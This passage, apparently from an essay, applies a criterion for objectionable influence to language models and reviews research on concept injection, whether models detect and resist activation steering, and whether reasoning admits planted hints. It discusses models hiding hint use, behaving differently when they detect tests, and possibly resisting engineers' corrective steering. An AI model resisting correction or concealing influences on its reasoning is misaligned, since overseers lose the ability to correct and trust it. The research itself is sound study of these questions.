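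The repair depends on what it means to have a reason. Suppose Sol's proof contained an error so subtle that neither he nor Priya could spot it. In one sense Priya has a reason to reject the proof, because it is flawed, but she can't do so. On that interpretation, honest teachers wrong their students whenever they make a convincing mistake. If she has a reason only when she is aware of it, then lies don't count as wrongful under the test, because the buyer of the crashed car isn't aware of any reason to doubt the dealer.

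A more promising version counts the reasons a person could find with reasonable effort, along with any that the influencer has hidden from her. It excuses Sol's honest mistake and condemns the car dealer's lie. It also explains why noticing and evaluating matter, since to resist reliably when she has reason to, a person must be able to find out that she has a reason and judge how good it is. The three conditions then become parts of one ability. Failing to notice an influence counts against that influence only when the failure could keep someone from acting on her reasons.

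This brings the criterion close to Douglas's rival account, but the repaired criterion still depends on what the person can do about an influence, whereas Douglas's account depends on how the change came about. The barista's antidepressant illustrates the difference. It works regardless of the customer's reasons for being gloomy, but he can use the mint to cancel it whenever he has reason to.

| Case | Criterion, if one failure is enough | Repaired criterion | Insensitivity to reasons |
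|---|---|---|---|
| Sol's proof | Objectionable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The craving Kurt caused | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable |
| Adams's tempting, if refusing is very costly | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable, at least for the craving |
| Adams's tempting, if refusing is fairly easy | Acceptable | Acceptable | Objectionable, at least for the craving |
| Electrode guided by accurate software | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable, if only Ana's side counts |
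| One brightened line, without slant | Objectionable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Antidepressant with a mint | Acceptable | Acceptable | Objectionable |

The table covers only objections to the influence on the mind. Adams still wrongs Wilson by trying to ruin her career, and the barista still puts a drug in someone's body without asking.

That trespass on the body makes the antidepressant a poor case for choosing between the two tests. A version of Buzzing Sound avoids the problem. Suppose Lucien is awake, and you start playing the noise of the lamp, tell him that it will probably cheer him up and why, and give him the off switch. The association still lifts his mood without regard to his reasons, but he can stop it as soon as he sees a reason to. This does not seem seriously wrong, which slightly favors the repaired criterion. Douglas could reply that the change is too small to count,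 or that Lucien waives his right by leaving the sound on.

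## Can language models notice activation steering?

Steering leaves no sign in the text a model reads, so to notice it, the model would have to detect the change in its own activations. The standard test is concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). An experimenter steers a model toward a known concept, asks whether it has noticed anything, and checks the answer.

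### How concept injection works

Suppose the concept is bread.

1. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before its reply begins. She does the same for 100 other words, averages those activations, and subtracts the average from the activations for bread. The result is the steering vector.
2. In a new conversation, she tells the model that she can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
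3. She asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. On injection trials, she steers the model with this vector at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials she adds nothing.

Lindsey used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to grade the replies. A reply counts as a hit if it is coherent, claims to detect an injected thought, and names bread or something closely related. The claim must also come before the word "bread" or together with it.

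The timing of a model's report matters because steering a model toward bread makes it talk about bread. After a few sentences, it could infer from its own words that something was odd, and so could anyone else who read them. Ana might similarly infer that she trusts Tom from having just lent him money. A model that reports an injection before its text shows any sign of one must be relying on something internal.

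Asking a model whether it has an injected thought is also a harder test than asking what it is thinking about. A steered model asked what it is thinking about might answer "bread" just because the steering vector makes that word likely.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored a hit on about 20 percent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The standard versions of the Claude models made no false claims in 100 control trials. When the prompt invited Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still scored hits on 18 percent of 50 trials. So it probably wasn't claiming to detect a thought just to have a reason to talk about the injected concept.

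Even so, Opus 4.1 failed on about four in five trials, and Lindsey had chosen the settings that produced the most hits. Someone trying to steer a model covertly would look for the settings that produced the fewest. But Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later Claude models may do better.

### Detection in open-weight models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject anything into a Claude model, but they can repeat the test on models whose weights are public. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues did so mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. They scored whether the model detected an injection separately from whether it named the concept. Under several wordings of the prompt, the model detected a moderate share of injections and never reported one when there was none. In one of these wordings, the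 researchers told the model to be conservative and said, falsely, that only a fifth of trials would contain an injection.

The ability seems to come from training after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released snapshots from each stage. After pretraining, and after further training on example answers, the model often claimed to detect thoughts whether or not there were any. It first distinguished trials with such thoughts from trials without them after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. The comparison between better and worse answers was essential, but the topic of the training data made little difference.

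Macar and colleagues found that Gemma answers "no" by default because of features in its later layers. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to many different disturbances and suppress those later features. Removing the direction in the activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, but also raised false positives from 0 to 7.3 percent. Some missed injections therefore seem to reflect a learned reluctance to claim inner states rather than an inability to sense them.

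In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) increased detection of steering in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without altering the model. They steered it only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about the steering. A language model stores some results of its earlier processing and uses them when it reads later tokens, so the model could detect the steering only through those stored results.

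With no further explanation, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability was 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

Other results make it doubtful that the explanatory document taught the model how to introspect. When researchers asked the vaguer question of whether some concept seemed particularly salient, meaningless filler text of the same length worked better than the explanation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, where guessing would give 50. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that some wordings may trigger a trained habit of denying inner states, while others avoid or overcome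 it.

They also estimated what Qwen would have answered if its processing had stopped at an earlier layer. Around layer 60 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 percent, but it fell sharply in the last few layers. So the model's intermediate layers can carry information about an injection even when its final answer is "no".

It isn't obvious whether a model has noticed steering if the resulting signal fades before it reaches the model's answer. Unless the signal affects the model's behavior in some other way, the model may have no chance to evaluate or oppose the steering.

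### Sensing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that when a model detects an anomaly in its activations, it usually cannot identify what the anomaly is. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When incoherent replies are excluded, Qwen detected 53.9 percent of injections at its best layer and Llama detected 31.7 percent. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. There were no false positives in the control trials, but the researchers ran only 30 on Qwen and 50 on Llama.

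"Apple" made up 74.8 percent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, and it was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If a model had a vague impression of an injected concept such as trumpets, its wrong guesses should lean toward music instead.

Timing also distinguishes detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen at the end of the question, it detected nearly as many injections as before, but at middle and late layers it named the right concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. With injections at layer 35, correct names appeared after about 43 words on average, and wrong ones after about 12. It seems that the model first detects a disturbance, and the vector then gradually makes it more likely to write the concept's name.

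Models can also detect disturbances that have no content. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested random noise and dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6 percent of the time. At the strongest noise, most models answered "yes" at least 95.9 percent of the time. Three models did less well, including the newer Gemma 4 31B.

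Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found better evidence that a model can name an injected concept when they let Qwen choose from a numbered list of nine. Under one prompt, it picked "programming" 99.9 percent of the time when that was the injected concept, and "death" 89 percent of the time, but it never correctly picked "cats" or "bread". They had removed the vector before Qwen answered and shuffled the list, so the vector couldn't simply have pushed the right word into the answer. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognizes them as effects of steering, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit.

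Naming matters for the criterion because a subject can't evaluate a change without knowing roughly what it is. If Ruth steers a model to be more trusting and it senses only that something is off, it doesn't know which of its judgments to check. Ana was in a similar position when the drug made her feel odd. A change of attitude might also be harder to recognize than an injected noun like "bread". Lindsey leaves open whether models could recognize injected preferences or behavioral tendencies, the changes people usually use steering to produce.

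### Whether steering just makes the model say "yes"

Critics suggest that the steering vector may make "yes" more likely whatever the question is. A lack of false positives in control trials doesn't rule this out, because those trials involve no vector. A better control is to steer the model and ask it unrelated questions.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They injected the same vectors while asking either about injected thoughts or about plain facts, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. They measured how far the model favored "yes" over "no" in logits, the raw scores that the software converts to probabilities. The strongest injection at the earliest layer shifted the model toward "yes" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. The two shifts were also almost identical at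 every other setting, so there was no sign that this model detected anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same bias toward "yes" in Llama 3.1 8B, but notes that models with more capacity may not have it.

Lindsey had already run a control of this kind on Claude and found that injecting concepts did not increase "yes" answers to 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". In *Introspection or entropy?*, Agastya Sridharan objects that counting answers can hide a bias. Suppose a model chooses only between "yes" and "no", and steering always shifts the balance 4 logits toward "yes". On a question where "no" starts 4 logits ahead, the probability of "yes" rises from about 2 to 50 percent. On a question where "no" starts 10 logits ahead, as it might when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat, the probability rises only from about 0.005 to 0.25 percent.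 The number of "yes" answers would rise sharply on the first question, which could be mistaken for detection, but barely change on the second.

Sridharan therefore compared the logit shifts in 14 open-weight models. On average, steering moved answers to the detection question no further toward "yes" than answers to the factual questions, though individual models differed widely in both directions. When the obvious answer was "yes", steering often moved the answer toward "no". Sridharan concludes that steering mostly makes a model less sure of the answer it would otherwise have given.

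In another of Sridharan's tests, models were about as likely to report a thought about oceans when the injected concept was masquerades as when it was oceans. But a model that sensed disturbances without knowing their content would behave the same way, so this result is stronger evidence against models' ability to identify the injected concept than against their ability to detect the injection.

In a reply to the post, the *Latent Introspection* researchers pointed out that Sridharan kept steering the models while they answered, which adds noise and makes it easier for a model to name the concept without recognizing it. They had removed the vector before the model answered, and in their experiment the answers to clear-cut questions hardly changed. But answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted toward "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points.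 Under some prompts, they shifted more than the answers to questions about injection.

The most demanding controls use questions that resemble the detection question. Lederman and Mahowald steered Qwen while asking whether someone had injected a thought into another model, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said "yes" to the question about hands 29 percent of the time and to the one about the cow 16.3 percent of the time. But at the better layers, it always reported injections in itself more often than it said "yes" to any of the control questions. So a bias toward saying "yes" probably explains some of Qwen's apparent detection, but not all of it.

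Macar and colleagues tested whether detected vectors simply point in a "yes" direction. If they did, steering along a line could trigger detection one way but not the other. For 23.3 percent of pairs of easily detected concepts, steering from either concept toward the other triggered detection. This rules out a single "yes" direction as the whole explanation, but it is compatible with Sridharan's account, on which a large disturbance in any direction could weaken the default "no".

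*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against both accounts, at least for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers tested six models that take both images and text, showing them a plain gray image during the main injection trials. Gemma detected 44.7 percent of injected concepts and made 3 false claims in 972 trials without an injection. It never reported random vectors of the same relative size, although a general loss of confidence should have affected those trials too. Steering also didn't change any correct "no" to a "yes" on 100 unrelated questions, though Sridharan's objection to counting answers also applies here.

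The result didn't carry over to newer models. Qwen3.5-35B detected 28 percent of injections, but it named the concept less often than when the researchers steered it and asked only for the first word that came to mind. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B detected only 2.7 percent. Gemma's detection rate fell to 15.3 percent when the image showed an unrelated object.

### Locating the disturbance

A bias toward answering "yes" can't help a model locate a disturbance. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into its processing of one of them, and asked which one. At the best setting, it was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, although it had failed the yes-or-no test. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that three models could locate injections better than chance even when the researchers shuffled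 the labels. The effect didn't appear when the researchers put the concept's word into the text instead of injecting the concept.

This is good evidence that models can use information about a disturbance, but it may not take much self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify from a model's activations which of nine sentences they had disturbed. It was right 37.2 percent of the time even when the model had random weights, compared with about 11 percent for guessing. A disturbance leaves an easily read trace, so a model could learn to report it without being able to inspect the rest of its processing.

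That matters less for the criterion than for theories of introspection. People can notice that they have been drugged because they feel dizzy, without knowing how the drug is affecting their judgment. But a model that detects steering by one kind of trace may miss steering that doesn't leave that trace. In Rubin and colleagues' tests, OLMo 3 32B located 89.6 percent of injections at the first layer but only 37.7 percent of equally strong ones six layers later.

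### How much a report tells us when steering is rare

Experimenters often steer the model on about half of the trials. Steering might be much rarer in ordinary use, and then a large share of detections can be false even if the false-positive rate is low.

Suppose someone steers one conversation in a hundred, and a model reports steering at the rates Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured for Gemma. Out of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 are steered, and the model reports 447 of them. It also falsely reports steering in about 306 of the other 99,000, at the measured rate of 3 in 972. So 447 of its 753 reports are correct, and a report raises the probability of steering from 1 percent to about 59 percent. The absence of a report lowers it only to about 0.6 percent.

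The same calculation gives very different answers for other published rates:

| Model and conditions | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Probability of steering, given a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B with images (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | 44.7% | 0.3% | 59% |
| Qwen 32B with the explanatory document (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 39.9% | 0.8% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B with the refusal direction removed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8% |
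| Qwen 32B without the document (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Most reports from the version of Gemma that detects the most steering are false alarms, so its reports are much less trustworthy than those of the first version in the table. That many false alarms might be acceptable if each report only prompted an engineer to check the logs, but not if the model refused to continue whenever it reported steering.

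A false-positive rate of zero would make every report of an injection correct, but short experiments can't establish that the rate is zero. Lindsey found no false claims in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. If Opus 4.1 had a false-positive rate of 3 percent and detected 20 percent of injections, and 1 percent of trials contained an injection, only about 6 percent of its reports would be correct.

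Ordinary conversations may also produce more false alarms than laboratory prompts do. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reworded their prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93 percent of pictures of objects even though nothing had been injected, naming associations such as "loyalty" for a dog. A report made under that wording would therefore be very weak evidence of an injection.

### Knowing how it happened, who did it and why

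A model may correctly detect a disturbance and name the concept without identifying steering as the cause. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in the usual experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added trials that used text instead of steering to push the model toward a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with the concept.

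Singh and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B rarely reported an injection on ordinary control trials, but often reported one when they had been manipulated through text instead. When the researchers added a separate option for manipulation through text, Llama did little better than chance and favored the answer that someone had altered its activations, while Qwen tended to answer that nobody had intervened. These models seem to notice that something is unusual without recognizing it as steering.

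Other results are mixed. When Lindsey injected a concept while a Claude model was reading an unrelated sentence, the model could often repeat the sentence correctly and, when asked a different question, name the injected concept. So models can sometimes keep injected content apart from what they read. In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' experiment, however, Gemma reported the injected concept as an object in the gray image in 22.7 percent of trials at the usual strength and 51 percent at twice that strength. Stronger steering may therefore be harder for a model to recognize as steering.

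Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar limit when they steered Qwen's activations but told it that they had fine-tuned its weights. Qwen did about as well as when they told it the truth, which suggests that it couldn't tell which they had done.

In most of these experiments, the prompt tells the model that a researcher is testing whether it can detect injected thoughts, so the model doesn't have to work out who is responsible or why. In De Marco and Douglas's terms, it learns the nudger fact by disclosure. It's hard to see how it could learn that fact from its activations, since a vector that makes a model more trusting would have the same effect whether a safety team or a fraudster added it.

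The prompt is also a form of type disclosure, since it warns the model that injections may occur, whereas covert steering comes with no warning. When Lindsey left out the warning and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent. But only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognized the injected concept. Macar and colleagues also found fewer detections and more false alarms when they didn't mention injections beforehand.

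On this evidence, covert steering would usually fail the noticing condition, at least for the models researchers have tested. An operator could make a model more likely to notice steering by telling it that steering is possible and asking whether it detects any. Researchers have also trained models specifically to detect steering, so steering those models could meet the condition.

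## Can language models resist activation steering?

Suppose Ruth steers a model toward bread while a user asks it how to add fractions. Even as she keeps adding the vector, the model could resist by explaining fractions from start to finish, or by starting to talk about baking and then returning to fractions. If the vector shifts an inclination rather than a topic, such as by making the model more trusting, the model could resist by not acting on it, for example by still asking for Tom's references.

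A model that breaks down under steering hasn't resisted it. Suppose a model is asked to explain fractions while being steered toward the topic of bread. If strong steering makes it write gibberish, it avoids talking about bread but still fails to explain fractions.

### Models trained to detect steering

Training can make models much better at noticing steering, so researchers can test whether noticing helps models resist. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open-weight models using 500 concepts. In half of the detection examples, they injected a concept and the model had to name it. In a quarter, they injected one concept while the prompt suggested another. In the rest, they injected random noise or nothing.

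They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of injections, up from 7.9 percent before training, and named the concept in 71.2 percent of cases. None of the seven models reported an injection on the 125 clean trials. But when the researchers varied where in the prompt they injected the vector, Gemma 2 9B made false reports on 4 to 6 percent of clean trials.

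The models had learned to detect only fairly specific kinds of interference. Gemma detected new kinds of vector only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the ones it had trained on. Singh and colleagues similarly caution that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general capacity.

To test resistance, Rivera and Africa asked five of the models 150 factual questions while steering them toward a particular wrong answer. The table gives the share of trials in which the models gave that answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

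| Model | Injections detected after training | Steered answer, before training | Steered answer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

After training, every model became easier to steer, by about 4 to 25 percentage points. This comparison probably overstates the harm, because incoherent answers don't count as successful steering, so some of the untrained models' advantage came from incoherence rather than resistance. At the highest steering strength, 55 percent of the untrained Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and often gave the wrong answer.

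The training also reduced general ability. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Halving the change to its weights brought the score back to 78.1 percent but cut detection from 95 to 43 percent.

In a second test, Rivera and Africa steered Qwen 32B toward complying with harmful requests. The untrained model complied with 1 percent of requests without steering and 19 percent under the strongest steering. The trained model complied with 23 percent and 55 percent. Training had therefore weakened the model's refusals even without steering, and the strongest steering raised its compliance by 32 points, compared with 18 for the untrained model.

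These results are good evidence that learning to detect steering didn't protect the models, but weaker evidence that detection itself makes a model more vulnerable. To establish that, researchers would need to compare these models with others fine-tuned just as heavily on something else.

### Why detection need not bring control

Detecting a vector helps a model resist only if the detection changes its answer. Rivera and Africa found that different vectors start out pointing in different directions inside Gemma, but over the later layers their effects turn toward one shared direction, which the model converts into a report. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, rises from about 0.2 to about 0.75. Rivera and Africa think this signal produces the report without counteracting the vector, so a model could detect vectors reliably without resisting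 them.

The training also rewarded the model for reporting steering correctly, but not for answering correctly despite it. Rivera and Africa suggest that resistance would probably require training that rewards correct answers under steering, and they leave open whether a model could learn to both report and resist steering well.

A model may also detect steering without identifying what to correct. Macar and colleagues found that detecting an injected concept and identifying it rely on largely distinct mechanisms.

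Language models have some control over their own activations. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, 2025) showed that models can learn from labeled examples to report and shift their activations along certain directions, though these directions capture only a small part of their internal activity. This does not settle whether models could use such control to counter a vector that someone else keeps adding.

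### Models that start again

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied recovery from steering in five models that nobody had trained to detect it. They asked each model 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while steering it toward an unrelated concept at every token. Another model split each answer wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

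In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, although the second still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4 percent of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8 percent it also improved on its first attempt. The other four models, all smaller, did so less than 1 percent of the time. Without steering, no model started over in 7,892 answers.

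The 3.8 percent covers only one visible kind of recovery. It leaves out answers that drifted back to the topic without comment, which the researchers tried to count but couldn't measure reliably, and answers that never drifted. There were probably a fair number that never drifted, because most first attempts were either largely on topic or completely derailed. In some of these the model may have stayed on task under pressure, but in others the vector may have been too weak to matter.

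Llama might start over because it detects the steering vector or because the text it has already written is off topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama the openings of off-topic answers as if it had written them, and let it continue. It started over 7.0 to 13.5 percent of the time, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95 percent of those restarts improved the answer. When steered on the same questions, it started over 2 to 3 percent of the time, and about half of the restarts improved the answer. So off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and ongoing steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to help.

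Their other control concerns how Llama stays on topic afterwards. Language models tend to continue with whatever the recent text is about, so a few sentences on probability might be enough to keep the answer there. For 447 recoveries, the researchers compared the relevance of three pieces of text, all written under steering:

- Text with nothing on topic before it scored 8.7 on average.
- Text that followed an on-topic passage, as long as Llama's own corrected text, scored 30.4.
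- Llama's own text after its correction scored 54.5.

The on-topic passage therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction, internal mechanisms, or both. Selection may also explain part of it, because they chose cases in which Llama had recovered. Its own text was therefore likely to score well, whereas the new continuations might or might not recover.

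There is some evidence that features inside the model contribute to restarts. When the researchers switched off 26 features associated with self-correction, restarts fell from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, while switching off comparable random features didn't reduce them. But about half of the 26 were at least as active in on-topic text as in off-topic text, so they don't seem to simply detect drift off topic.

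### Prompting and practice

Llama recovered more often when McKenzie and colleagues told it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. The share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, and the share with a successful restart rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the prompt, so Llama recovered more often because it restarted more often.

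Some of the other prompts told the model it was being steered and named the concept. They also helped Llama, but less, which suggests that watching for drift is more useful to a model than knowing its cause. However, a warning might prevent drift without triggering a restart, and the count of restarts would miss this. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) found that warnings rarely helped models whose steering had changed how they understood the user's request.

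Fine-tuning had a similar effect to prompting. The researchers trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples in which a model goes wrong, says so and starts again. Training on more of these examples made the model start over more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed flat. It seems easier to teach a model to say it has made a mistake than to teach it to recover. However, the researchers tried only one training method, and it did not include practice under steering.

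### How strong the steering is

Steering has to be fairly strong before a trained model detects it. Gemma detected nothing at a strength of 0.5, 56 percent of injections at 1 and 94 percent at 2. Rivera and Africa explain this sharp rise with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here α and v are again the strength and the steering vector, and Σ describes how much the activations ordinarily vary in each direction. Doubling the strength doubles the ratio. If activations follow a bell curve, as the paper assumes, and the detector gives false alarms 1 percent of the time, ratios of 1, 2 and 4 give detection rates of about 9, 37 and 95 percent.

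Models seem to recover only at intermediate steering strengths. Weak steering barely disturbs the answer, and very strong steering makes the model too repetitive to correct itself. When McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths, restarts peaked at 2.7 percent of answers, at a strength slightly below their usual setting. But they had only about 226 answers at each strength, so the peak is about six restarts and its exact position is uncertain.

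Very strong steering also makes it hard to tell resistance from breakdown, so a model that shows less of the steered trait hasn't necessarily resisted. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that stronger steering tends to bring out more of the intended concept, but that past a certain point the model becomes less fluent and follows instructions less well. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), expression of the steered trait itself rose with strength and then fell.

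*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering had less effect on larger models, and suggests that their additional processing may "drown out" the vector. If so, a model could resist steering without noticing anything. However, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) argues that the same nominal steering strength can be a very different intervention in different models. After adjusting for this, it found no significant trend with model size.

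### Recovering without knowing, and knowing without recovering

When Llama stops writing about body positions and returns to probability, it may have no information that anyone has steered it. It has still resisted in the criterion's sense, because it kept the vector from determining the topic of the rest of the answer. Liliana likewise refuses the pudding without knowing that Giovanni arranged the counter. But Llama does not resist very often, and its resistance is only partial, as the reference to Snell's law shows.

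A low recovery rate doesn't by itself show that a model can't resist steering. The prompt that quadrupled Llama's restarts is a little like the vouchers for cocaine users, because it suggests that Llama often doesn't try to recover when it could. But about half of its attempts still failed, so the result doesn't show that resisting is easy.

This kind of resistance also depends on the model having a task that the steering visibly disrupts. McKenzie and colleagues left out the more abstract concepts because models struggle to recognize steering toward them as abnormal. If Ruth makes a model more trusting and a user asks whether Tom sounds reliable, a warm answer is on topic, so the model is more like Tess, who has no diet for the pudding to conflict with.

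Steering can also distort the reasoning a model would use to check itself. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), models steered toward a wrong answer sometimes made up support for it, or gave an answer that didn't follow from their reasoning.

The unwilling addict knows about his craving, tries to refrain, and gives in. Rivera and Africa's results don't establish that steered models fail in the same way. They tested the models' reports of steering and their factual answers separately, so a model that gave a wrong answer may not have detected the steering at the time. They also didn't measure whether the models tried to give the right answer and failed.

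Unsteered models provide a closer parallel. *Answer Thrashing*, notes on a system card by Anthropic, describes a model that kept writing "81.0 mW" although its own reasoning had reached a different answer. In another case, the model kept typing the wrong name in some code and wrote "I literally cannot help myself". Whether or not those words expressed anything, its output conflicted with what it was trying to write.

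Suppose a model has morally relevant interests and can notice and evaluate steering but can't resist it. The steering is objectionable if the test requires only one of these three abilities to be missing, but not if it requires all three to be missing. On the second reading, engineers could make steering acceptable by teaching the model to notice and evaluate it, even if the model remained just as easy to steer. That seems wrong, for the same reason that Ruth can't excuse drugging Ana by pointing out that Ana felt odd.

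Being able to remove the steering would protect a model more than resisting it one answer at a time. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, gave OLMo-2-32B a tool for clearing an unexplained "adjustment" to its internals. At full strength, the model cleared vectors associated with negative states such as distress on about 35 percent of turns, compared with about 7 percent for random vectors. It once cleared a negative vector in the same turn that it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. A model can therefore act against steering while denying that it has any experiences to report, though this one knew about the adjustment and could read the text it produced while steered.

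A steering vector's effects can last after it is removed. Berg and Kaiser also steered models while they processed passages about one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and asked them to choose a zone. In five of the seven models, the steering clearly affected the choice, even when the visible text was identical.

### Resisting helpful steering

McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model can't tell helpful steering from harmful steering. Engineers may steer a model to make it more truthful, and safety researchers may steer it so that it doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test. The ability to resist an attacker's steering could interfere with both uses. Rivera and Africa add that a model that detects steering during a test might change its behavior, which would make the results misleading.

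How serious this is depends on what triggers the resistance. Llama seems to restart mostly when its text doesn't answer the question, so the restarts might interfere little with steering that makes an on-topic answer more honest. Nobody has shown this yet, and McKenzie and colleagues list safety-relevant steering as an open question. A model trained to counteract every vector it detected would be more worrying, because it would resist steering by its engineers as well as by an attacker.

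The repaired criterion seems to avoid this problem, since it requires only that a subject can resist when it has reason to. A model has reason to resist a push toward a false answer, but perhaps not a push away from dangerous behavior. But a model that needs correction may be a poor judge of which pushes it has reason to resist. The manic patient's doctors faced a similar problem, and they didn't leave the decision to his judgment while he was manic.

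Until engineers have good grounds to trust a model's judgment, it seems reasonable for them to keep the ability to correct it and to guard against harmful steering mainly by controlling who can change its activations. Similarly, people with brain implants need secure devices more than the ability to resist stimulation. If the model has interests, the criterion may still count against steering it, but preventing serious harm to people can outweigh that objection.

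## Can language models notice and resist prompts?

Controlling who can change a model's activations doesn't control what people write to it. If Ruth wants a model to trust Tom, she can add "Give Tom the benefit of the doubt" to the text it reads. The criterion seems to allow this, because the sentence stays in the context, where the model can quote it if a user asks why it is being so generous, point out that it comes with no reasons, or refuse to follow it. The model can read a company's instructions even when the company hides them from users, as companies often do.

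That argument is strong for plain instructions but weaker for the rest of what a model reads, because a model can read words without knowing what effect they have. Suppose a user gives the model a file on Tom containing four references, and Ruth has put the warmest one first. In De Marco and Douglas's terms, the order of the references is the environmental fact, which is visible in the text. The effect fact is that the first reference may affect how the model reads the others, which the file doesn't mention. The nudger fact is that Ruth chose the order to help Tom. A model can usually tell from markers in the text which parts came from the company running it and which from the user, but the markers don't show who originally wrote a document, or why.

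### Hints that change answers

Researchers plant hints in prompts to test whether models report being influenced by them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a simple version of this test. A model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then pick one of the other options at random and add a line before the question saying that a Stanford professor thinks it is the answer. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

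In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave hints to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often used a hint without mentioning it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites acknowledgment rates as low as 25 percent.

It also reports that models acknowledge hints far more often in their thinking than in their answers. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in 87.5 percent of the thinking text but only 28.6 percent of the answers. Someone who read only the answers would conclude that the models had overlooked most of the hints.

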